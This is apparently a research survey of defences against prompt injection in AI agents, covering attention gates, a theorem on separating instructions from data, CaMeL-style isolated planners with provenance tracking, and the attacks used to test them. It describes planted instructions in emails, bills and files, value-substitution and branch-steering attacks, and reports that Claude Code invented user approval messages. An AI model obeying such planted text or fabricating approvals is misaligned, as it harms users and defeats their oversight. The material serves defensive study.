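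Shilov and colleagues suspect that the training contributed more to the loss of ability than the rotation did. Both the rotation and SecAlign involved fine-tuning on single-turn examples, and SecAlign lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on the same five-example test from 56.3% to 16.1% without any change to the architecture. A rotated model trained on long conversations with tools might therefore keep its abilities, but nobody has shown this yet.

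Their own design leaves the original weights alone. Attention in each layer runs through several parallel "heads", each of which decides separately how much to draw from every earlier token. Shilov and colleagues sort tokens into three channels: trusted text, untrusted text and the template's own tokens. They then give each head a set of gates. If $s_j$ is the head's ordinary score for token $j$, $c_j$ is that token's channel and $c_n$ is the channel of the token being processed, the share of attention that token $j$ receives is

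$$\tilde a_j = \frac{\sigma(g_{c_n,c_j})\,e^{s_j}}{\sum_i \sigma(g_{c_n,c_i})\,e^{s_i}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the learned number $g$ into a gate between 0 and 1. Suppose a head gives equal scores to the user's request and to an instruction on a web page. Without gates, each gets half of the attention. If the gate is 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the web instruction's share falls to $0.1/1.1$, or about 9%. A head that helps the model follow instructions can thus give the web page little attention, while a head that copies facts can keep attending to it. Training adjusts only the gates, which number 18,432 in gpt-oss-20b and 46,080 in Llama-3.3-70B.

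To test this, Shilov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train other language models to write successful injections. They trained separate attackers against different targets and tested each one on all the models. For each model, the table gives the best attacker's success rate on InjecAgent and the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro with five examples, in percent.

| Model | Measure | No defence | SecAlign | Gates |
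|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | attack success | 97 | 85 | 10 |
| gpt-oss-20b | accuracy | 68.3 | 59.4 | 67.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | attack success | 99 | 82 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | accuracy | 56.3 | 16.1 | 54.8 |

This is the best evidence so far that an architectural change can protect a capable model without degrading it. The gates and SecAlign performed about equally well on fixed attacks against agents, so the gates' advantage is in resisting adaptive attacks and preserving the model's ability. The low attack success rates may partly reflect how the attackers learned. The attacker trained against the gated gpt-oss-20b succeeded in only 3.2% of its training attempts, so it had few successes to learn from. On both models, the attacker trained against SecAlign did better against the gates than the one trained against the gates.

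An attacker who can see the weights can search for attacks more directly. Shilov and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to improve such a search specifically against the gates. On AgentDojo cases, the search reached a 50% success rate after about $6 \times 10^{16}$ arithmetic operations, compared with about $2.2 \times 10^{16}$ for the undefended model. The gates nearly tripled the computation needed to reach that rate, which is useful but far from a security boundary.

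### A label the model can ignore

Outsiders can't forge these labels, but attacks still succeed because a label only marks the text, and the model still has to act on the label. With the rotation, a classifier could identify data tokens in Llama 3.1 8B with perfect accuracy at the input. But the same model had a separation score of 83.1%, so it still followed about 17% of the planted instructions that it would have followed as real ones.

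Part of the reason is that attention combines the states of many tokens into one. The state from which the model predicts its next word therefore contains contributions from both the user's request and the email. Although the software can label each input token with its source, this combined state has no single source. A later layer can compute how much the email influenced it only if training has preserved that information in a usable form.

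Training also has to connect the label with obedience, as it does with a reserved token. This can easily go wrong. In Kariyappa and Suh's work on Qwen, the role vectors started out so small compared with the network's internal states that the defence worked poorly, and they had to make the initial values five times larger. The model can also still learn shortcuts, such as ignoring whichever instruction came last, as happened with SecAlign. A label on every token gives training a better signal, and the gains over markers in the gradient attacks suggest that this helps, but the quality of the training examples still matters.

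*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that even if a model never follows instructions found in data, hostile data can still corrupt what an agent passes to its tools. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice and the invoice contains a criminal's account number, the agent can send the money there while following only the user's instruction. Labeling an installation manual as data also doesn't settle which of its instructions the agent should follow. Shilov and colleagues therefore limit their claim to cases with a hard boundary, where outside text is meant only as data, and present their gates as a complement to the instruction hierarchy.

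### Does a theorem rule out separation?

Some researchers argue that models without architectural separation can never be secure. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, present a proof, and compare the problem to programs that mistake data in memory for code. Their theorem covers models with three features:

- Trusted and untrusted text pass through the same vectors and layers.
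- Nothing in the architecture guarantees that the two remain separate in their effects.
- The same computation produces decisions such as whether to refuse a request or call a tool.

They define a security property called semantic-faithful control. Let $s$ be the trusted instructions, and let $u$ and $u'$ be two pieces of untrusted text with the same meaning, such as a sentence and its base64 encoding. If $C$ stands for the model's decisions about refusals, tools and the like, the property requires that

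$$u \equiv u' \;\Rightarrow\; C(s,u) = C(s,u')$$

The content of untrusted text is allowed to affect these decisions, but its encoding is not. No defence that works only inside the shared computation can guarantee this for every input, according to the theorem.

The proof begins with the difficulty of telling where a vector came from. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, even the best possible classifier makes errors at the rate

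$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - TV)$$

where $TV$, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two sets of vectors have identical distributions and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Words such as "the" and "write" have the same input vector in either role, so there is always some overlap at the input. Deeper in the network, context could separate them, and there Pant and colleagues assume that an overlap remains. The formula allows the error to be tiny, since a distance of 0.98 gives an error of 1%.

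The main argument is that training alone can't guarantee correct behaviour. Any meaning has an unlimited number of encodings, through paraphrase, translation, odd characters or meaningless suffixes. Developers can train and test on only finitely many of them, and correct behaviour on those doesn't logically imply correct behaviour on the rest. Untrusted text reaches the model's decisions through attention, so an untested encoding could change those decisions. A guarantee would require a part of the architecture that forces all encodings of a meaning to have the same effect.

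This argument is sound up to a point, but its result is weak. The same reasoning shows that no finite collection of photographs can guarantee that a trained classifier will recognize every cat. The result sets no minimum failure rate above zero, so a model that failed once in a billion attempts would be consistent with it. Pant and colleagues acknowledge that they rule out only perfect prevention and that imperfect defences are still worthwhile. Yet they end the proof by concluding that the model must treat some pair of equivalent texts differently, which doesn't follow from the lack of a guarantee. For example, a model that refused every tool call and every request would satisfy the property on all inputs, tested or not.

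Semantic-faithful control also differs from resistance to prompt injection. A model that obeyed every planted order, however the attacker encoded it, would fully satisfy the property. It would violate the property if it refused a user's dangerous request in English but granted the same request in base64, even though no order had been planted. Pant and colleagues tried five kinds of attack on two small models, and both refused every time. The attacks changed only the length and wording of the replies, which the researchers concede is not strictly a violation.

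They exempt ASIDE from the theorem because its rotation gives instructions and data different vectors that nobody can forge. This seems too generous by their own standard, which requires a tag that every layer preserves and attention cannot modify. ASIDE applies its rotation only once, at the input, and relies on training for the rest. The rotation doesn't force the model to react in the same way to a sentence and its encoded version, so the argument about finite training still applies. It also applies to the attention gates, which weaken the influence of untrusted text but don't remove it. Closing every gate completely would achieve the separation the theorem requires, but the model could then no longer read an email it had to summarize.

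### Labels and the model's own voice

All of these methods label text by its source, but they do much less to reduce the assistant's tendency to continue someone else's text. When Claude answered the message "{prompt}" with computer code, a user label would have correctly identified the message's source. Like a reserved token, though, it would only have added to the evidence that the text was a chat.

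The messages that Claude Code invented on behalf of its users are a harder case because the model wrote them itself. The software can label a token only after the model has produced it, so a label can't stop the model from writing "Human:" and a sentence of approval. In Wu and colleagues' scheme, though, the invented approval would have the label for the model's own output, and a model trained to accept permission only from user tokens might decline to act on it. Shilov and colleagues put the model's output in the same trusted channel as the user's messages, so their gates would treat the invented approval exactly like a real one.

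## The security case for enforcing the boundary outside the model

Better training and changes to the architecture make a model less likely to obey an order planted in an email, but neither can guarantee that it never will. Many security engineers therefore assume that the model will sometimes follow planted instructions, and they try to design the surrounding software so that it can do little damage when it does. Part of their case comes from the history of other systems that mixed commands with content.

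### Telephones, databases and memory

AT&T's old telephone network is the best-known case of the in-band signalling that Hines and colleagues compared to prompt injection. A 2,600-hertz tone on the voice line meant a long-distance line was idle. A caller could dial a free number and then play that tone into the phone. The distant exchange would release the line and wait for a new number, which the caller supplied with more tones. The billing equipment still recorded a free call. The security expert Bruce Schneier recalls in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) that a toy whistle from a cereal box made the right sound.

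AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but that stopped only particular tricks. Signalling System 7, which became standard in the 1980s, moved the commands to a separate channel, so sounds on the voice line could no longer control the switch. It gave less protection against people who reached the new channel, because the system largely treated every connected company as trusted. Outsiders who later gained access used it to track phones and intercept text messages.

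Databases had a similar weakness. A website that looks up customers by name might build its query by pasting whatever the visitor typed into a line of SQL, the database's query language. If the typed text contains a quotation mark, the database may treat the rest of it as part of the command, which is called SQL injection. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command first, with a placeholder for the name. The database parses the command before it receives the name, so nothing in the name can change the command, and the database can only compare the name with other names.

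According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites, after a decade of breaches led to safer defaults. These defaults work without recognizing attacks, so a new phrasing doesn't defeat them. But they only prevent input from changing the command, so a visitor can still type somebody else's name and the database will look that person up.

The third case is computer memory, which holds both a program's instructions and the data it works on. In a buffer overflow, an input too long for its space overwrites whatever lies next to it, which may include the address of the next instruction to run. Attackers used to send machine code as input and overwrite that address so that the processor ran their code. In the 2000s, processors and operating systems began to mark memory that holds data as non-executable, which stopped code sent this way from running.

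Attackers then sent only addresses, which made the processor run pieces of the program's own code in an order they chose. Newer defences restrict the program to the jumps its design allows. Even then, an attacker may be able to change an ordinary value, such as the one that records whether a user has logged in, so that the program runs its own code in the proper order and still lets the attacker in. Blocking foreign commands shifted attacks to the values that legitimate commands use, and the same shift has since happened with AI agents.

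### Why a prompt is not a query

David C considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it can lead developers to expect an equally complete fix. A database's parser separates commands from values before anything runs, and a language model has no such stage. The software around the model can parse a chat template's grammar perfectly, but the model doesn't have to follow that grammar when it responds to the words between the markers. This is why Llama-3.1-8B obeyed about half of the harmful orders planted in a correctly marked tool result.

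CERT.at (2025), an Austrian security team, describes an actor who slipped a wedding promise into a colleague's copy of the script, so the colleague said it on set. Whether the promise counts depends on where the sentence came from and what the speaker took it to be, not on the words alone.

Schneier gives a second reason why the fix used in telephone networks doesn't work for these models: people want data to change what the models do. Someone who asks for a reply to a letter expects the letter's language, tone and questions to shape the reply. By contrast, a customer's name in a parameterised query has one narrow use, so restricting it to that use doesn't make the database less useful. Schneier's essay doesn't distinguish training, which changes a model's weights, from reading an email, which changes only how the model continues one conversation, but the argument depends only on the second.

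Sources differ on whether prompt injection can be solved. In 2024 Schneier expected that some researcher would eventually separate the two paths. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, from January 2026, calls the problem unsolvable, but later says that nobody knows whether a model that takes commands and untrusted input through one channel can be made immune. The second statement is easier to defend, since even the proof by Pant and colleagues sets no minimum failure rate. David C likewise writes only that complete mitigation may never come.

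David C prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that someone without its privileges can trick into misusing them. Developers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary software, but a language model is "inherently confusable", in David C's phrase, so they should limit what it can do when confused. David C takes one simple rule from an online discussion, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have no tools that the stranger shouldn't have. An organization that cannot tolerate the remaining risk should not use a language model for the job.

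Official advice in 2026 takes the same position. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) says that agents inherit their underlying models' vulnerability to prompt injection. Agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain co-wrote it, according to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*. Britain's own guidance recommends starting small and planning for failure, and describes repetitive, well-understood, low-risk tasks as the most promising uses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) treats a successful injection as the first of seven stages in an attack. Later stages include gaining privileges, spreading to other systems and finally doing the damage, and defenders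 can interrupt any of them.

### Making the plan before reading the email

An agent can imitate the SQL remedy by using one model to choose actions and another to read the email. Willison (2023) proposed this design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never receives outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text and has no tools. After the quarantined model summarizes an email, the privileged model receives only a name for the summary, such as "email-summary-1", which it can use to have the software display the summary.

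Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues found a gap in this scheme in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich. Suppose the user wants to send Bob a document and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, and an instruction hidden in the notes could make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model would then send the document to the attacker. As in the login example, the attack changes only a value, not a command.

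Their own system, CaMeL (short for Capabilities for Machine Learning), also tracks where each value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The privileged model writes this request as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter then runs the program and records each value's source.

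| Step in the plan | Carried out by | Result | Source on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the latest email | email tool | the text of the email | the email's sender |
| Find Bob's address in it | quarantined model | one email address | the email's sender |
| Send the reminder to that address | email tool, if the policy allows it | a sent message | wording from the user's request, address from the email's sender |

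Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. The privileged model never reads the instruction, and the plan has no step that forwards anything. The quarantined model does read it and may well follow it, but that model can't call tools, and the interpreter accepts only an email address from it, so the worst it can do is return the wrong address.

Before the last step, the interpreter applies the policy for sending email, a small function that checks the tool, its arguments and the recorded sources, then allows or refuses the call. In Willison's example, the software sends the message if the user's settings already mark the address as trusted, and otherwise prompts the user. It has to prompt the user even for Bob's real address if that address is new, because both his address and the attacker's would have come from the email.

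The record also lists who may read each value, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026). A policy can therefore stop a confidential document from reaching anyone who isn't on its list, even if the user asked to send it and the plan contains the right steps.

None of this depends on how well the model resists persuasion, so an attacker gains little from better wording. That sets CaMeL apart from the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke with tailored attacks. Willison, who regards a 99% detection rate as a failing grade in security, called CaMeL the first mitigation claimed to offer strong guarantees. In *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, Schneier (2025) said it looked like an important advance.

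### Results on AgentDojo

Tallam and Miller (2025) report in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, a critique from a security start-up, that CaMeL completes 67% of AgentDojo's tasks. Later tests by other groups show what the two parts of the design, the fixed plan and the policies, each contribute. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, first with only the fixed plan protecting the user and then with the policies switched on as well. They also tested their own agent, Randori. The team ran each task three times without an attack and three times with each of nine planted instructions. Some of the CaMeL runs under attack didn't finish, and the table leaves those out.

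| System | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, plan only | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL, plan only | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 378 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policies | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 231 of 231 |
| CaMeL with policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 357 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 430 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 432 of 432 |

The fixed plan alone blocked more than 99% of the attacks. Garby and colleagues attribute much of this to the fact that two thirds of the task and attack combinations need a tool that no sensible plan for the task would include. For example, a plan for summarizing recent transactions has no step for sending money. The figure probably overstates the plan's protection, since AgentDojo's injected instructions weren't written with CaMeL in mind, and an attacker who knew the design would target the values instead.

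The policies stopped the remaining attacks and nearly halved the number of tasks completed. Many banking tasks require the agent to act on something it has read, such as the amount on a bill, and a strict policy blocks such actions. With only 16 tasks, the margins of error are around 20 points, too wide to rank Randori against CaMeL without policies. The drop with policies on is better supported, because it occurred with both models, and a similar system by another group fell from 15 of 21 tasks to 8 on AgentDojo's Slack suite.

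Randori avoids most of this loss through a mechanism Garby and colleagues call endorsement. While writing the plan, before any outside text reaches it, the planning model can declare that a particular untrusted value may be used for a particular purpose. MiMo-v2.5 completed 64.6% of the tasks with endorsement and 54.2% without it. However, the checks would offer no protection if the planner endorsed too much.

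Both attacks that succeeded against Randori exploited an endorsement. The user had asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request. To block this, the agent would have to notice that the request looked suspicious, and a record of where the data came from can't show that. The CaMeL paper describes the same case and excludes it from the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop.

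In two attacks on CaMeL without policies, the user had told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model, which couldn't see the file, wrote a program that would read each instruction and call whichever tool it named. Text in the file could then trigger any tool, much as if the agent had no fixed plan. The program was a reasonable interpretation of the request. When a user wants the agent to follow a document, such as an installation manual, a plan made in advance must either leave room for the document's instructions or fail to do the job.

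### What smaller models do to the guarantee

CaMeL also needs a model that can write a working program without seeing the data. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL on 15 open models, 13 of them with 12 billion parameters or fewer. It compared CaMeL with three other systems in which the agent's own model writes something for the software to enforce. In Progent, the model writes a list of permitted actions; in IPIGuard, a graph of tool calls; and in DRIFT, an expected sequence of calls with a checklist for their arguments. The table gives averages across the models and the number of successful attacks in 13,935 attempts.

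| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |

When a model wrote a bad permission list, the software enforced it and let attacks through, but a bad CaMeL program usually didn't run. On one model, this happened in 68% of runs. CaMeL lets the model try up to ten repairs, which helps explain why it used more than three times as many tokens as the undefended agent. The overhead is similar with GPT-4o, a stronger model. The median AgentDojo task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

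Larger models did not write safer permission lists. In the Qwen3 family, attacks on agents protected by Progent succeeded 3.0% of the time with the smallest model and 14.2% with the largest, because the larger models followed planted instructions more often and their permission lists didn't offset this. CaMeL's programs did improve with model size in the Gemma family, where the share that wouldn't run fell from 22.9% to 3.3%. The low completion rates in the table may therefore be due more to small planners than to CaMeL's design.

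Xu and colleagues built CapLite, which takes security decisions away from the model. Fixed rules sort the tools into those that only read and those that change something, mostly by the verbs in their names. The model must commit to its list of changes before it reads any tool output. The software then carries out a change only if every argument that determines who or what it affects, such as a recipient or an amount, appears word for word in the user's request. No attack succeeded, including two kinds that Xu and colleagues designed specifically against CapLite.

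The rule is quick and easy to check, but imprecise. In the example with Bob, the address appears only in the email, so CapLite would stop and ask the user. Every such question counted as a failure in the test, and these questions made up 8% to 12% of CapLite's failures. Most of the other failures came from poor planning. The model often left out a change that the task needed, and it could not write a plan that loops over records or depends on what they contain.

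### Checking the checker

CaMeL's security guarantee depends on its interpreter working correctly, and Garby and colleagues found several flaws in that interpreter. For example, it treated text as trusted even after a program had inserted an untrusted value into it. It could also leak secrets. The interpreter marks a variable as secret if a line that depends on a secret changes it. But if the secret causes that line to be skipped, the variable keeps its old value without a mark, and anyone who sees that value can infer something about the secret.

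An attacker can exploit the second flaw only if the plan contains the right kind of code, and the planner normally reads nothing an attacker wrote. The possible exception is when a program fails. CaMeL then sends the error message back to the planner for another attempt, and that message may depend on outside text. CaMeL censors these messages, but without a formal guarantee. Randori tests and revises its program on invented data until it works, so it never has to repair a plan after seeing the real data. Garby and colleagues also gave a computer-checked proof that their interpreter rules out this class of leak in any program without endorsements.

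Flaws like these are bugs in ordinary software, which is one of the better arguments for enforcing the boundary outside the model. Engineers can find the faulty line, correct it and prove some properties of the corrected code, which nobody can yet do for a model's tendency to obey instructions in an email.

An interpreter can also check a plan before any of it runs. CaMeL's policies look at one tool call at a time, so a long task may fail at its last step after using many tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the plan into a diagram of every path it could take and have a standard verification program test rules such as

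$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\text{send money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient tainted} \lor \text{amount tainted})\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every path", and a value is tainted if it derives from an untrusted source. If some path breaks a rule, the planner receives a description of that path and tries again. Rules can also cover the order of events, such as requiring the agent to get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

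A much simpler design, similar to the rule David C recommends, switches off dangerous tools when the agent first reads untrusted text. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) calls this a fence and applies it to an AgentDojo attack in which a bill contains an instruction to pay the attacker as well. The fence disables the payment tool when the agent reads the bill, and in the strictest version the tool returns only in a new session. This prevents the theft, but it also means an honest user can't have the agent read a bill and pay it, unless the design allows some payments through another check, such as a list of approved payees.

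A companion analysis, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), proposes that under such designs, a planted order should reveal nothing that an ordinary message in its place couldn't have revealed through the same task. This standard allows for some disclosure because some tasks inherently reveal information to outsiders. If a user tells an agent to answer every invitation with the user's free dates, anyone who sends an invitation learns those dates.

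### Steering a fixed plan

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to isolate because they normally look at the screen before each click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) has the privileged model write the whole plan in advance, with a branch for everything that might appear. A quarantined model then reports what is on the screen, and the software follows the matching branch. The plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches on AgentDojo.

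Without protection, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 of the automatically checked tasks. With the isolated design, it completed 31 of those on the first attempt and 62 within five attempts. Foerster and colleagues report the 62 as retaining 57% of performance, which assumes that someone can pick out the successful attempt.

Planted text can't add a step to such a plan, but it can affect which branch runs. For example, nearly every plan for a web task includes a branch that closes a cookie notice if one appears. Foerster and colleagues call this kind of attack branch steering. They placed an imitation notice inside an advertisement, the quarantined model reported a cookie notice, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site using only steps from the user's plan.

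The policies that protect email don't help much here, because software can check what "Send an email to this address" means, while a click at a certain point on the screen might do anything. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model for confirmation, and found attacks that got past both. These checks rely on models recognizing a trick, so they have the same weakness as the defences that isolation was supposed to replace. Isolation still limits the attacker to the branches that the planner wrote, and steering several of them in the right order is much harder than taking over the agent outright.

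### The people around the system

Someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Tallam and Miller point out that a large company may have hundreds of tools, each with its own policy, and that inconsistencies will develop. They also note that CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted. If a user pastes a stranger's email into that request, the stranger's words reach the privileged model, the one component that the design requires to be kept away from untrusted text.

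If the software asks for approval every time a new address turns up in an email, users will start clicking "yes" without reading, as the CaMeL paper acknowledges. Willison mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged. A system that asks less often has to trust more values by default. The right balance depends on the user's work, so an interpreter's designer can't set it for everyone.

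The paper discussed in Willison's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) openly accepts another drawback, which is that its patterns deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. That may suit a company automating a narrow process, but it suits a general assistant much less, because users may ask for something no one planned for.

### Text that no policy covers

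All these systems control actions, and a misleading answer involves no action by the agent. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a hotel's reviews, and one review contains an order to praise the hotel. The quarantined model may follow the order, and the interpreter will display the summary because the policies treat displaying text to the user as harmless. The user then books the room. AgentDojo has one attack of this kind, which succeeds if a certain sentence appears in the agent's final answer. CapLite doesn't defend against it, and Xu and colleagues left the attack's 20 cases out of their success rates. Tallam and Miller add that a summary might repeat a planted order to forward a file, and the reader might carry it out.

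The software could attach a warning that the summary draws on outside text, but nearly every useful summary would carry the same warning. Judging whether the summary is fair requires understanding the reviews, and the system leaves that to the quarantined model, which is the one under attack. Even an agent with a perfect interpreter therefore still needs training and architectural changes.

External controls also don't change how the models write. A quarantined model that should summarize a letter may continue the letter instead. If the plan requires an email address, the interpreter will reject the result, but if it requires a paragraph, the interpreter will accept a continued letter as readily as a summary. In a plain chat without tools, such as the one in which Claude answered "{prompt}" with computer code, the interpreter has nothing to check.

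Enforcing the boundary outside the model can do more about the user approvals that Claude Code invented. If publishing an article requires the user to press a button, the model can't publish it by writing "Please deploy", though it may still mistake that sentence for the user's. This works only if the surrounding software accurately records who approved what, which Claude Code's has not always done.
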